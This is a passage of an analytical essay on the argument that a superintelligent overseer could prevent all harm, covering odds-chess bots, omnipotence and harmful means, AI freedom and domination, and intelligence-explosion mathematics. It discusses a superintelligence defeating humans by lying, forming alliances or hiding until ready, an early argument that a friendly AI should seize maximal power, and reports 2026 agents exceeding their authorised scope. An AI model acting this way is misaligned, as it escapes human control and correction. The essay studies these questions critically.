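Modest claims are much easier to support. No known law of physics prevents an AI from halving the number of deaths from disease, so a forecaster might say the chance that this is feasible, given enough time, is close to 100%. The forecast then depends almost entirely on whether the AI would find a way, and its intelligence is a strong reason to think it would, even if nobody can say which treatments it would use.

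A failed attempt is also stronger evidence that a feat is impossible when the AI attempting it is more intelligent. Suppose a feat has a 50% chance of being feasible, and engineers have a 10% chance of finding a way to do it if there is one. If they try and fail, the chance that it is feasible drops only to 47%. If an AI with a 99% chance of finding a way tries and fails, the chance drops to 1%.

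### Chess with missing pieces

Chess players have long evened up games by removing some of the stronger player's pieces, which is called giving *odds*. Odds games provide a way to measure how far skill can make up for a bad position.

*When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* describes games that the blogger titotal played against the chess engine Stockfish 14. He put his own rating at about 1100, compared with about 2200 for a master. Based on his and Stockfish's ratings, his chance of winning an equal game was one in 1.3 million. When Stockfish started without its queen, he won nine games out of ten by avoiding blunders and exchanging pieces whenever he could. When it started without its two bishops, Stockfish won about half the games. When it started without a rook, it won almost all of them, and he needed about 50 games to win one. He concluded that a large enough disadvantage makes a task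 too hard for any intelligence, and that people are mistaken to expect a superintelligence to overcome any shortage of resources.

Readers on LessWrong, where the essay appeared as *When do brains beat brawn in chess?*, objected that he had tested the wrong kind of player. Stockfish chooses moves on the assumption that its opponent will reply perfectly, whereas a good human who gives odds complicates the position and sets traps, hoping for mistakes. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* illustrates the difference with rock-paper-scissors. Someone who picks each option at random a third of the time cannot be exploited, but gains nothing from an opponent who always plays rock.

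The readers were right. Developers adapted Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, to play against fallible humans while missing pieces. According to *Search-contempt* (2025), which describes one of the methods, before 2023 even the best engines could not consistently beat players rated above 2000 when giving up pieces at the start. That method added about 150 rating points to the Leela bots' results against people online.

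The table gives some results since then. Scores count a draw as half a point, and "3 min + 2 s" means each player has three minutes for the game plus two seconds for each move.

| Date | Human player | Bot's handicap | Human's time | Score, human–bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | David Navara | Knight | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | 7–3 |
| 2024 | Aleksandr Lenderman | Knight | 15 min + 10 s | 3–15 |
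| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | Knight | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | 4.5–9.5 |
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | Knight | 60 min + 30 s | 4.5–3.5 |
| January 2025 | Fabiano Caruana | Knight | 3 min + 2 s | 0.5–8.5 |
| Mid-2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 3 min + 2 s | 4.5–9.5 |
| November 2025 | 17 players in Jerusalem | Rook | 90 min + 30 s | 9–22 |
| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | Queen, in return for a knight | 3 min + 1 s | 20–14 |

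All the named players are grandmasters. Navara and Liang had almost identical ratings, and Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) attributes the reversal between their matches to a neural network trained specially for odds games. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that an early version of that network had already beaten Lenderman in an unofficial match.

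More calculation alone would not have produced this improvement. *Search-contempt* explains that the developers limit the bots to examining about 800 positions per move when the queen is missing and 20,000 when a knight is. Beyond some point, further searching makes a bot play more like an ordinary engine, which is worse at odds chess.

The time allowed for each game also affects the result. Benjamin had an hour for each game and won narrowly, while Caruana, then second in the world rankings, lost heavily in fast games a day later. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps to run the bots, reported both results in a forum discussion with Uri Blass (2025), *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Kaufman (2025) wrote that Nakamura lost 14–2 with an extra knight and was surprised to lose with an extra rook as well.

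The Jerusalem games allow a rough estimate of how much difference thinking time makes. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) compares them with fast games against grandmasters from the world's top 50. The bot also gave up a rook in those games, and it won 39, drew 11 and lost 9. It performed about 600 rating points better in the fast games. Even in the slow games, it played up to 12 people at once on a home computer and spent little time on its moves. In every rook-odds game that a human won, the human scored at least 97% on the website's measure of accuracy.

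A strong enough human can still beat the bots when their handicap is large enough. Xiong won a $300 prize for beating the bot that gives up its queen for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that he lost on his first day and that, of the titled players who tried at this speed, only he came out ahead. So people can also learn to use an advantage.

These figures come mainly from the team that builds the bots, and some of the matches were short or informal. But the pattern is clear enough to undermine titotal's experiment, though not his broader point. A queen is worth far less against an opponent trained to exploit mistakes than it was against Stockfish, but some positions still can't be won. For example, nobody could win with only a king, however weak the opponent, because a king can't give checkmate on its own.

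The bots win from bad positions because humans make mistakes, which limits what chess can show about an overseer. In the forum thread *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*, Brunetti and Kaufman (2024) argued over what to play in a position that loses against perfect replies. Kaufman preferred a move that allowed a brilliant checkmate, because even a grandmaster might miss it. He said a 1% chance is better than a 0.001% chance, and the bots are very good at finding such chances.

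A superintelligence might therefore defeat people who start with far more money, weapons and computers than it has. It would have more ways to win in the real world than in chess, since it could lie, make alliances or hide until it was ready. The odds matches make such a victory more plausible than titotal's games suggested. They are no evidence that it could overcome a physical limit, because a player can win when a human opponent gets tired, runs short of time or falls into a trap, none of which applies to a law of nature.

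### What if people misjudge the limits?

Supporters can reply that people are bad at judging what is feasible, and odds chess is a good example. In March 2025, a LessWrong reader quoted Kaufman, who accepted that the chess bots' progress must stop somewhere but added that "we keep blowing by what we thought those limits were!" Few people in 2020 would have predicted that a computer could beat a grandmaster who had an extra rook.

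Part of this reply is correct. A forecaster who has thought of only one way to reach a goal, and doubts that it would work, may underestimate the chance of reaching the goal. If there were 100 independent routes, each with a 1% chance of being feasible, the chance that at least one is feasible would be about 63%. The forecaster should ask whether *any* route is feasible, including those that nobody has thought of.

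But routes are rarely independent. If a physical law blocks the goal itself, it blocks all 100 routes, and adding more makes no difference. Unknown methods are therefore a good reason for optimism only when the known methods each face a different obstacle.

The air conditioner is a weaker example than it first appears. People in the eleventh century already knew that a house could be cooled, and Yudkowsky's own version has them using river water. They just didn't know how an air conditioner would do it. The chess bots did surprise people about what was attainable, but people had misjudged how often strong players go wrong, and the bots won within the rules.

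A better version of the reply would point to feats that experts called impossible but somebody later achieved. Suppose a forecaster gives a feat a 1% chance of being feasible, then learns that experts were wrong in one out of five comparable cases. He should raise his estimate, perhaps to 20%. An AI certain to find any feasible method would then have a 20% chance of success. That chance would reach 100% only if the experts were wrong every time, which a history of occasional mistakes cannot show.

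## Would unlimited power make the choice of means morally irrelevant?

A forecaster can sometimes predict an AI's results correctly without considering its methods. Whether it is acceptable for the AI itself to disregard its methods is a moral question. Supporters of the overseer argument think it is, as long as the AI's power is unlimited.

Their reasoning starts from the excuses people give for harmful methods. A surgeon who amputates a crushed leg does her patient a serious injury, and her excuse is that nothing else would have saved his life. If she had a drug that would save both the leg and the life, she would have no excuse. An AI with strict omnipotence would always have the drug. In steps, the argument runs:

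1. A good agent uses a harmful method only when no harmless method would achieve an equally good result.
2. A strictly omnipotent agent can bring about anything logically possible.
3. For every good result, some harmless way of reaching it is logically possible.
4. So a good and strictly omnipotent agent never has to use a harmful method.

Even if an AI had unlimited power, it would not follow that its choice of means was morally irrelevant. An omnipotent surgeon could heal a limb without amputating it, so she would have no excuse for amputating, and her choice of method would matter more than an ordinary surgeon's.

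The same reasoning appears in the *problem of evil*, the question of why anyone suffers if God is all-powerful, all-knowing and wholly good. Such a God could not justify suffering as the only way to achieve something. Barta's (2023) draft paper *The Tri-Opti Compatibility Problem for Godlike Superintelligence* applies the problem to AI. Barta borrows the philosopher J. L. Mackie's argument that God's three properties are inconsistent, but adds that many people see loopholes in it.

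Step 3 has exceptions even for a strictly omnipotent agent, because some good things logically require something bad. Nobody can forgive an injury that never happened. People's wishes can also conflict in ways that no power could resolve. After the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed a world without misery in *The End of Suffering?*, one reader joked that he would accept everyone being happy and well off as long as he was happier and better off than everyone else. Two people with that wish cannot both get it. Most of the harm that people worry about, such as disease and hunger, is not among these exceptions.

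### When harmless methods run out

The argument fails much more often for an AI that has to obey physical law. Suppose a deadly new virus appears in a town of 10,000 people. A strictly omnipotent overseer would remove it from every body at once. A physically limited overseer might need ten days to make a vaccine, and until then it would have to confine people to their homes or let the virus spread. If it could not yet tell which 50 people were infected, it would have to confine all 10,000, including 9,950 who posed no danger. If it had only enough power and equipment to treat 30 of the 50, it would also have to choose which 20 to leave untreated.

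Greater intelligence might cut the ten days to two, but people would still spend those two days locked up or at risk. The overseer would then be like the surgeon without the drug.

Barta reaches a similar conclusion from engineering. A design is *Pareto optimal* when nobody can improve one feature without making another worse. He imagines an AI that is as powerful, as knowledgeable and as good as physical law allows, and argues that beyond some point it could gain more power or knowledge only by becoming less good. One of his examples is surveillance, which might help an overseer find harm but would reduce people's freedom. Barta thinks theologians can always imagine some way for God's properties to fit together, but the designers of an AI don't have that latitude because they have to work within the limits of physics.

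He also suggests that a godlike AI may be impossible, and that people should assume so by default, because one conflict between power and goodness would prove him right, whereas his opponents would have to rule out every possible conflict. This makes his claim easier to prove if it is true, but gives no reason to assume it. Some of the conflicts he describes are far-fetched, such as a physics experiment that needs so much energy it destroys whoever performs it. The surveillance example is more convincing, and a single real conflict of that kind is enough to refute the harmless-route argument for an AI with physical limits.

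Shortages might also be permanent. When a student feared that the Singularity would remove all suffering and make life pointless, Aaronson replied that suffering would probably survive any Singularity, because populations grow until resources become scarce again, as Thomas Malthus had argued. A reader added that this holds even in an infinite universe if nothing can exceed a speed limit. The volume that an expanding civilization can reach grows at most with the cube of time, so it increases eightfold between year 1,000 and year 2,000, while a population that doubles every 50 years grows about a millionfold.

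People might choose to have few children, as many already do in rich countries. If they did not, an overseer could prevent poverty by restricting births. Yudkowsky's Sysop, for example, might require a minimum share of resources for each new person. Parents who could not provide that share would have a complaint against the overseer.

### A rescue that goes wrong

An AI that could use a harmless method still needs a reason to choose it. Yudkowsky (2007) made this point in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* with an imaginary device, the Outcome Pump, which contains a tiny time machine that keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome happens. The device works within the laws of physics and breaks down if its owner asks for something too unlikely.

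In the story, the pump's owner uses a wheelchair and cannot go into a burning building to fetch his mother. The pump cannot take instructions in English, so he shows it her photograph and sets it to favour futures in which she is further from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. The pump has a button for registering regret, and it is set to make any future in which he presses that button extremely unlikely. As he reaches for it, a burning beam falls and crushes him.

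The pump was powerful enough to have a firefighter carry the mother out, but nothing in its settings favoured a living mother over a dead one. If the owner forbids explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. He would also have to specify that she should not be burned or terrified, and say whether he would accept the death of the family dog, or of a convicted murderer, to save her. Yudkowsky concluded that no wish is safe if it is "smaller than an entire human morality".

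A stronger pump would be more dangerous, because greater power makes additional harmful methods available as well as harmless ones. It could move the mother further by setting off a nuclear weapon or flinging her out of the Solar System.

The story depends on how strongly the settings reward distance. Suppose that, without the pump, the fire has a 10% chance of ending in a rescue and a 0.01% chance of ending in an explosion. If the pump treats both outcomes as equally good, a rescue remains 1,000 times as likely. An explosion becomes more likely only if the settings favour it by more than 1,000 to 1. An owner who asked only for his mother to be 100 metres away within twenty minutes would therefore probably see a firefighter bring her out. But this works only because rescues are common. No ordinary event ends all harm, so an owner who asked for that could not rely on the pump to achieve it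 in a familiar way.

In a note added in 2024, Yudkowsky explained that the essay was about how much a person would have to specify to make an AI *want* the right things. He complained that people had misread it as a claim that a superintelligence could not understand human values. An AI might know that the man wants his mother alive and still not care.

Supporters can fairly answer that their overseer is assumed to mean well, so it would send the firefighter. But this reply relies on the overseer's goodwill, not its power, and an overseer with such goodwill would not treat the choice of means as irrelevant.

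### Is the rule against harmful means only for humans?

The first step of the harmless-route argument allows a good agent to use harmful methods when it has no alternative. Many people think some methods are wrong even then, and say that the end does not justify the means. *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (Yudkowsky, 2008) defends this rule on unusual grounds. Humans evolved in a way that often makes them sincerely believe they are acting for the good of the group when they are benefiting themselves. A revolutionary may honestly think that everyone will be better off if he seizes power, then abuse it as his ancestors did. Yudkowsky describes such a person as running on "corrupted hardware", so his feeling that a harmful act is justified is poor evidence that it is. People therefore do better to follow a flat rule against cheating to gain power or committing murder, even when breaking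 it seems to be for the best.

He tested this on a standard puzzle in which a train is about to kill five people, and the only way to stop it is to push one innocent person into its path. A human could reply that nobody with a human brain can be certain the killing is necessary. Yudkowsky thought this reply was somewhat evasive. He pointed out that every legal system accepts that it will imprison some number of innocent people in order to catch the guilty, even if nobody writes the number down.

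He dropped the rule for an AI without the human bias. He expected any decent superintelligence to find "a superior third alternative", which is a cautious version of the harmless-route argument, but he did not claim that it would always find one. If only two options existed, and the AI had taken into account how its example would affect the humans watching, he would not be alarmed to hear it say it should sacrifice one person to save five.

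Yudkowsky also imagined minds with the opposite bias, which overestimate the harm they do to others whenever they benefit themselves. They would refuse to breathe for fear of using up someone else's oxygen, and would need a rule that the ends do *not* prohibit the means. In his view, such moral rules correct for the faults of a particular kind of mind.

This view goes back to *Creating Friendly AI*, in which Yudkowsky argued that a friendly AI above the human level should acquire as much power as it can, as fast as it can. He called this verdict "strictly contingent upon the statement that only humans are corruptible by power". Evolution gave people the tendency to abuse power because it helped their ancestors reproduce, and he saw no reason for it to appear in a mind that did not evolve. By 2008 he was comparing a friendly AI corrupted by power to a computer whose transistors start to bleed.

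Some moral philosophers would object that the rule exists mainly to protect the man's right not to be killed, rather than to correct for bias. On their view, a perfectly unbiased killer would violate that right just as much. Yudkowsky explicitly rejected this view. He tried to follow the prohibitions, but did not think they were right apart from their consequences. The two sides disagree about whether pushing the man would still be wrong if the person pushing him were certain to be correct. Anyone who thinks it would be wrong has a reason to apply the rule to an overseer as well.

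Another objection is that an AI can be wrong without being corrupt. Its builders may pass on their own biases, or give it a goal that differs slightly from the one they intended. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 decisions, and in one of them killing one person really is the only way to save five. The AI recognizes that case, but in one of every 1,000 other decisions it wrongly concludes that it must kill one person to save five. It will kill about 11 people to save five. If it makes this mistake only once in 100,000 decisions, it will kill about 1.1 people on average for every five it saves.

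The harmless-route argument makes this objection stronger. A more powerful AI would have more harmless methods, so it would less often really need to kill anyone. Suppose the need arises once in a million decisions instead of once in 10,000. The more accurate AI would then again kill about 11 people for every five it saved. An overseer's belief that it must do harm should therefore arouse more suspicion than a weaker agent's, unless the overseer's judgement has improved at least as much as its power.

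Yudkowsky could reply that he was discussing AIs that make well-calibrated estimates, and that such an AI would do this calculation and hold back. But people would first have to know that they had built one. He took this problem seriously in 2001, when he proposed that programmers teach a young self-improving AI that it is fallible. An AI that normally made about 1,000 improvements to itself in a day would then stop and call for help if it made 50,000 without anyone checking them.

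In 2026, AI agents exceeded their authorised scope while pursuing goals that people had assigned to them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated one such incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI, whose agents were involved, later cancelled the release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns*. These cases concern present systems and do not prove anything about an overseer.

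### What does "all harm" include?

In 2001, Yudkowsky sometimes summed up the aim of friendly AI as "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". The word "involuntary" leaves room for choice. For example, he asked whether a doctor who gives a dying patient a lethal injection is unfriendly if the patient has asked for it with full understanding. Kaj Sotala, a transhumanist who commented on Aaronson's post, likewise wanted to remove only involuntary suffering and did not object if someone preferred to go on suffering.

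The qualification is sensible, but it does not settle what an overseer should do about risk. Someone who climbs a cliff without ropes accepts a chance of dying, although he does not want to die. Stopping him would be coercion, but if the overseer lets him climb, he may suffer an involuntary death. It could hide a net at the bottom, but that would deceive him about the danger. If it told him about the net, he would no longer be taking the risk he came for. No amount of power can give him both real danger and guaranteed safety, so this is another exception to step 3.

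Better foresight would make the overseer's choice harder. If the overseer knew the man would fall and die, letting him climb would mean allowing his death, rather than just the risk of death that a friend allows.

Suicide raises a similar difficulty. Another of Aaronson's readers noted that families, advisers and prison staff already prevent many people from dying when they want to, sometimes by force-feeding them. He asked whether it would be right to make people less suicidal by changing their brains, and whether this should be done against their will. An overseer would have to answer such questions for everyone, and either answer involves something many people regard as harm.

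An overseer could also reduce suffering by changing people instead of their circumstances. Sotala described the philosopher David Pearce's idea of minds that run on "gradients of well-being". A starving person would feel mildly good and a well-fed person much better, so people would still have a reason to look for food. If the aim is only to end suffering, feeding the hungry and altering their minds both achieve it. Most people would care a great deal about which one the overseer chose and whether it asked them first.

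The word "suffering" is vague, since people use it both for losing a close game of chess and for dying painfully of a disease. Aaronson could easily imagine a good life without serious suffering. He left open whether an ideal life would include occasional setbacks and frustrations, but an overseer ordered to prevent *all* harm would have to decide.

### Would people become pets?

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that intelligent machines might decide to keep people as pets, if people were lucky. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak later said that he would like to be the family pet and have someone take care of him all the time. The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks this would be bad even with a kind owner. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) sets out Sparrow's argument and replies to it.

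Sparrow relies on Philip Pettit's account of freedom as *non-domination*. One party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices and the other cannot control whether it does. A horse whose rider lets it wander is not free on this account, because the rider can pull on the reins at any moment. A friendly superintelligence could always overrule people, so it would dominate them even if it never overruled them.

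In 2001, Yudkowsky had replied to a related worry, that an overseer would constantly get in people's way. He wrote that "omnipotence does not imply meddlesomeness, or intrusiveness". A man who disliked interference might do whatever he wanted with his own property and never notice the Sysop, until he tried to build a laser aimed at his neighbour's house and got an error message. This is a good answer to someone who objects to interference itself, but it does not answer Sparrow, because the man who never builds a laser is still like the horse on a loose rein.

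It would also not be enough for the AI to ask people what they want and take their views into account. Sparrow compares the AI to a government, which has to explain itself to its citizens and which they can overthrow if its explanations do not convince them. He doubts that anyone could overthrow a superintelligence. If no one could, people could refuse its decisions only when it let them, so they would not really have the power to refuse.

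Luck replies that the same argument would apply to God, who could interfere in anyone's life and whom nobody could remove. Anyone who accepts the argument should therefore hope that God does not exist. That consequence will trouble some people, but others could accept it.

His second reply is more persuasive. He describes two futures in which a friendly AI helps to transform humanity, but people become decadent and fearful and decide to attack every alien civilization that has a superintelligence or is close to building one. In the first future, the AI cannot act against humanity's interests, and humans destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In the second, it can, and it prevents the attack. Luck prefers the second future, although the AI dominates people in it. He concludes that people should want to be *optimally* free, which means as free as possible while leaving a well-motivated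 ruler able to interfere for the right reasons. He compares this with parents' power over their children, which nobody could remove without making the children worse off.

The story shows that domination can do more good than harm, especially when it protects outsiders. It does not show that domination does no harm, and Luck does not claim this. He thinks it would be wrong to stop a parent who scolds a child slightly too harshly, but right to stop one who burns a child with a cigarette. So preventing an unjust harm is not always enough reason to interfere. He acknowledges that the comparison with parents is imperfect, because children are vulnerable in ways that adults are not. He is not particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of ruler.

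If Pettit is right about freedom, greater power cannot solve this problem, because the power itself makes people unfree. An overseer could restore their freedom only by giving them a real ability to remove the overseer. But then a majority could remove it in order to mistreat a minority, or an aggressor could trick people into switching it off, so the overseer could no longer guarantee that nobody would come to harm.

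## Would self-improvement lead to unlimited ability?

The first premise of the overseer argument is that a self-improving AI's abilities would grow without limit. But an AI could keep improving for ever and still never exceed a fixed level of ability. Walsh (2016) gave a simple example in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*. If each new system improves by only half as much as the last one did, the improvements never stop, but the AI never more than doubles its original intelligence.

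The outcome of self-improvement depends on how much each round adds and how long it takes. Ord (2026) works through the mathematics of both in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*.

### When does growth reach infinity?

Many models of self-improvement use one equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is some measure of the AI's ability, dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, and k is a constant. If r is 1, an AI that is twice as able improves twice as fast, and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, doubling the AI's ability less than doubles its speed of improvement, and growth is slower than exponential. If r is above 1, doubling its ability more than doubles the speed, and the curve has a finite-time singularity.

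The table shows how long each doubling of ability takes, in years, if the first one takes a year.

| r | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Type of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | Linear |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.4 | 2 | 2.8 | Quadratic |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Exponential |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | Infinite after 2 years |

No value of r produces a ceiling. Even if r is far below zero, so that progress gets much harder as the AI improves, A eventually passes every level, though that may take longer than the age of the universe. The equation therefore can't be evidence that self-improvement is unlimited, because anyone who uses it has already assumed that improvement never stops.

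In some recent models, A stands for the efficiency of AI software and r can exceed 1. On a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. They will make less than twice as much progress, because they duplicate some of one another's work and each discovery leaves harder ones to find. In these models r = 1 + λ − β, where λ is at most 1 and falls as duplication increases, and β is higher the faster ideas get harder to find. With illustrative values of λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, r is 1.3 and the model has a finite-time singularity. If β is 1 instead, r is 0.8 and it has none. Ord points out that these models describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence.

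He also considers what happens when the speed of improvement is some other function of ability, f(A). A small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time needed to reach infinity from a starting level A₀ is the sum of all those small times:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If this integral has a finite value, growth has a finite-time singularity. Otherwise, ability never becomes infinite, however fast it grows.

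Suppose an AI starts at A = 2, with time measured in years. If f(A) = A², the integral equals one half, so ability becomes infinite after six months. If f(A) = A log A, the integral is infinite. Ability then passes 6 after one year, 160 after two, a million after three and 27 quadrillion after four. It grows faster than any exponential but remains finite at every date.

Ord thinks A log A could describe a real case, in which A is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rises with the logarithm of that number because they learn a little from one another. Kurzweil preferred this form because he could not see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge.

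Modellers whose equations contain a finite-time singularity don't take the infinity literally. Ord is not sure anyone in the field believes it will be reached. Bacteria in a dish grow exponentially until they run short of food. A biologist can use an exponential curve to describe the early hours without expecting an infinite number of bacteria. In the same way, a curve that heads for infinity might describe most of an AI's rise even if the rise stops at a million times the starting level.

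### How long does each round take?

These equations treat improvement as continuous, but a company must design and train a model before using it to build the next one. Ord calls the length of each round the generation time, and it affects the result more than the size of each improvement does.

Suppose an AI starts with ability A = 1 and completes one round of self-improvement a year, each adding A² to its ability. Its ability grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million after five years. Under the continuous equation dA/dt = A², ability would become infinite after one year. With yearly rounds it always stays finite, because a finite number of finite steps cannot add up to infinity. A finite-time singularity therefore requires the rounds to get shorter quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time.

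In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff considered what would happen if AIs took over the work of making computers faster. Each time computing speed doubled, the AIs would also run twice as fast and finish the next doubling in half the time. If the first doubling took two years, the second would take one year, the third half a year, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, computing speed would become infinite after four years.

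Now suppose that no doubling can take less than a week. The first seven doublings are unaffected and take just under four years. The eighth would have taken less than a week, so it and every later doubling take a week each.

| Time since the start | Speed with no floor | Speed with a one-week floor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 times | 2 times |
| 3 years | 4 times | 4 times |
| 3.5 years | 8 times | 8 times |
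| 4 years | Infinite | 256 times |
| 5 years | – | About a billion billion times |

From then on, speed doubles 52 times a year. This is exponential growth, although far faster than any in the history of computing. With a minimum doubling time of three months, speed would settle at 16-fold growth a year, and with a minimum of one year, it would only double each year.

Ord gives two examples to show that the time each round of improvement takes matters much more than the size of the gain. In the first, every round multiplies an AI's ability A by an enormous factor, 2^A, but the nth round takes 1/n years. The sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … grows without limit, so the AI never completes infinitely many rounds and its ability stays finite. In the second, the nth round adds only 1/n to the AI's ability but takes 1/n^1.01 years. Those times add up to about 101 years, by which point the AI's ability is infinite.

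Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. He estimates that designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines would take decades, and that designing better training for a model takes months. An AI can rewrite its scaffold (the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools) in seconds, but these rewrites will probably soon stop bringing improvements if the model itself stays the same.

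He therefore expects an explosion, if one happens, to have several phases. Progress is exponential while humans do the research. It then speeds up as AI takes over the work and generation times fall, settles into a faster exponential when those times can't fall further, and finally levels off.

### Where could an explosion stop?

Ord lists six kinds of ceiling:

- *Intelligence itself.* Even a perfect reasoner would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent". It would still have to run experiments to learn about the world, and it could lose a game that was unbalanced against it.
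- *Resources.* The Solar System has one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and expanding beyond it would be slow. The next section covers the physical limits on computing.
- *The type of hardware.* The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- *The type of software.* The best possible neural network may be far less intelligent than some other design running on the same computers.
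- *Training data.* Much of what people know has never been written down, and an AI might have no way to learn it during a rapid explosion.
- *The starting point.* The first self-improving AI may have flaws that stop its progress before it reaches any of the other limits.

Ord warns that an explosion could stop well short of the first of these limits, and that different explosions could stop at different levels. Writers who assume that an explosion ends only at that limit often treat the resulting AI as all-knowing or perfectly rational. The possibility of different stopping levels is also a problem for the premise that one superintelligence can take control and keep it, because an overseer built from neural networks might reach the limit of that design and then face a rival with a better one.

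But a ceiling can lie far above human ability. Suppose that Solomonoff's researchers, with the one-week floor, reach a hard limit when they are a million times faster than at the start. They would reach it about four years and three months after they began. A civilization of such researchers could then do in a month what would take the original ones more than 80,000 years, as long as the work needed only thought, though being a million times faster would not make them a million times cleverer. A ceiling would therefore mean that an AI's abilities are not unlimited, but not that the AI would be weak or that people could control it.

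### Would an infinite score mean infinite ability?

Some measures of ability can become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. One is the average number of tasks an AI completes between mistakes. An AI that gets 90% of its tasks right makes a mistake every 10 tasks on average. At 99%, it makes one every 100 tasks, and at 99.9%, one every 1,000. At 100%, the average is infinite, but the AI has only gone from nearly perfect to perfect on one set of tasks.

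Ord makes the same point about the *time horizon*, a popular measure of AI progress published by the research nonprofit METR. It measures how long a task an AI can reliably complete, based on the time the task takes a skilled person. An AI with an infinite time horizon would never fail at the kinds of computer work in METR's tests. That AI might still learn slowly or lack creativity, and another AI might solve much harder problems.

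Even unlimited computing power might not produce unlimited ability. Much recent progress has come from training AI on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. Performance may level off on tasks that lack such a check, however much computing power the AI has. Preventing harm is one of these tasks, because nobody has a set of correct answers to check against.

The choice of scale also affects how growth looks. A chess engine that gains 100 rating points every year is improving linearly by that measure, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by about 78% a year. Walsh noted that exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear on a logarithmic scale. Unlimited growth remains unlimited on that scale, because if a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm. It looks limited only on a scale with a maximum, such as the percentage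 of correct answers.

### The exchange between Walsh and Yampolskiy

People were arguing about these limits before today's language models existed. Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, expected AI to surpass humans within 30 or 40 years, but he gave six reasons to doubt that runaway growth in its intelligence would follow. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replied to each one, although he had raised very similar objections a year before Walsh.

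Walsh's example of improvements that keep halving shows that diminishing returns can create a ceiling. Yampolskiy correctly answered that they need not, because the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … has no limit even though each term is smaller than the last. But unlimited growth doesn't guarantee great power, because it can be very slow. The sum passes 10 only at its 12,367th term, so an AI that improved in this way once a week would need about 237 years to become ten times as able as it was at the start. An AI with a ceiling at 1,000 times its starting ability could be far more powerful than this one.

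Walsh also argued that physical laws would limit any thinking machine. He accepted that the limits are probably much higher for electronic machines than for brains, but saw little reason to think that limits on intelligence are far beyond human level. Yampolskiy replied that the limits may be so far away that nobody would ever notice them. Neither man estimated where the limits are, so the exchange doesn't settle whether they are just above human ability or far beyond it.

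Walsh's main argument was that being good at a task is different from being good at improving oneself. Neural networks had become much better at recognizing speech, but this had not helped them improve the methods used to train them. Yampolskiy agreed that this was probably the strongest objection, but answered that a superintelligence would by definition be better than humans at AI research too. Walsh's example is less convincing now, since AI systems do much of the work of building their successors.

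Finally, Walsh pointed out that there are problems no computer program can solve, however fast it runs. Yampolskiy replied that an AI does not have to solve them to be superintelligent. That is a good defence of superintelligence, but it means accepting that an AI's abilities would have a limit.

### Can measurements show whether an explosion is coming?

Measuring how an AI's speed of improvement changes as its ability rises would be a useful way to settle the matter. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) propose such tests in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, based on records that AI companies already keep. If a 1% rise in ability goes with a rise of more than 1% in the speed of improvement, they treat this as a warning of runaway growth.

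Ord shows that such measurements cannot confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the rest of the curve. Suppose researchers find that the speed of improvement is A² at every level they have tested, up to A = 1,000. If it stayed A² at all higher levels, ability would become infinite. If it were only 1,000 × A above that level, growth would become exponential and ability would stay finite. The researchers' data would be the same in both cases. Progress could also look slow at every tested level and explode later. Ord still counts the measurements as some evidence, but thinks researchers should also track generation times and how far they could fall.

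Small errors in estimating r also make it hard to predict whether ability would become infinite. Suppose ability initially grows at 100% a year. If r is 1.01, it becomes infinite after 100 years, but if r is 0.99, it never does. Yet after five years, the AI would be 169 times as able as at the start if r is 1.01 and 132 times as able if r is 0.99, and current measures of intelligence are too rough to tell these apart reliably.

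Jafari and colleagues' other proposal avoids this difficulty. If limits on electricity or data transfer keep the speed of improvement below a fixed maximum at every level of ability, a finite-time singularity is impossible, whatever the shape of the curve. But this is true only while the limits remain in place, and a more capable AI might find ways to get more electricity.

### Where does the feedback loop stand?

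AI already helps to build better AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that the company listed about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, and that Claude itself graded how far each kind of work was automated.

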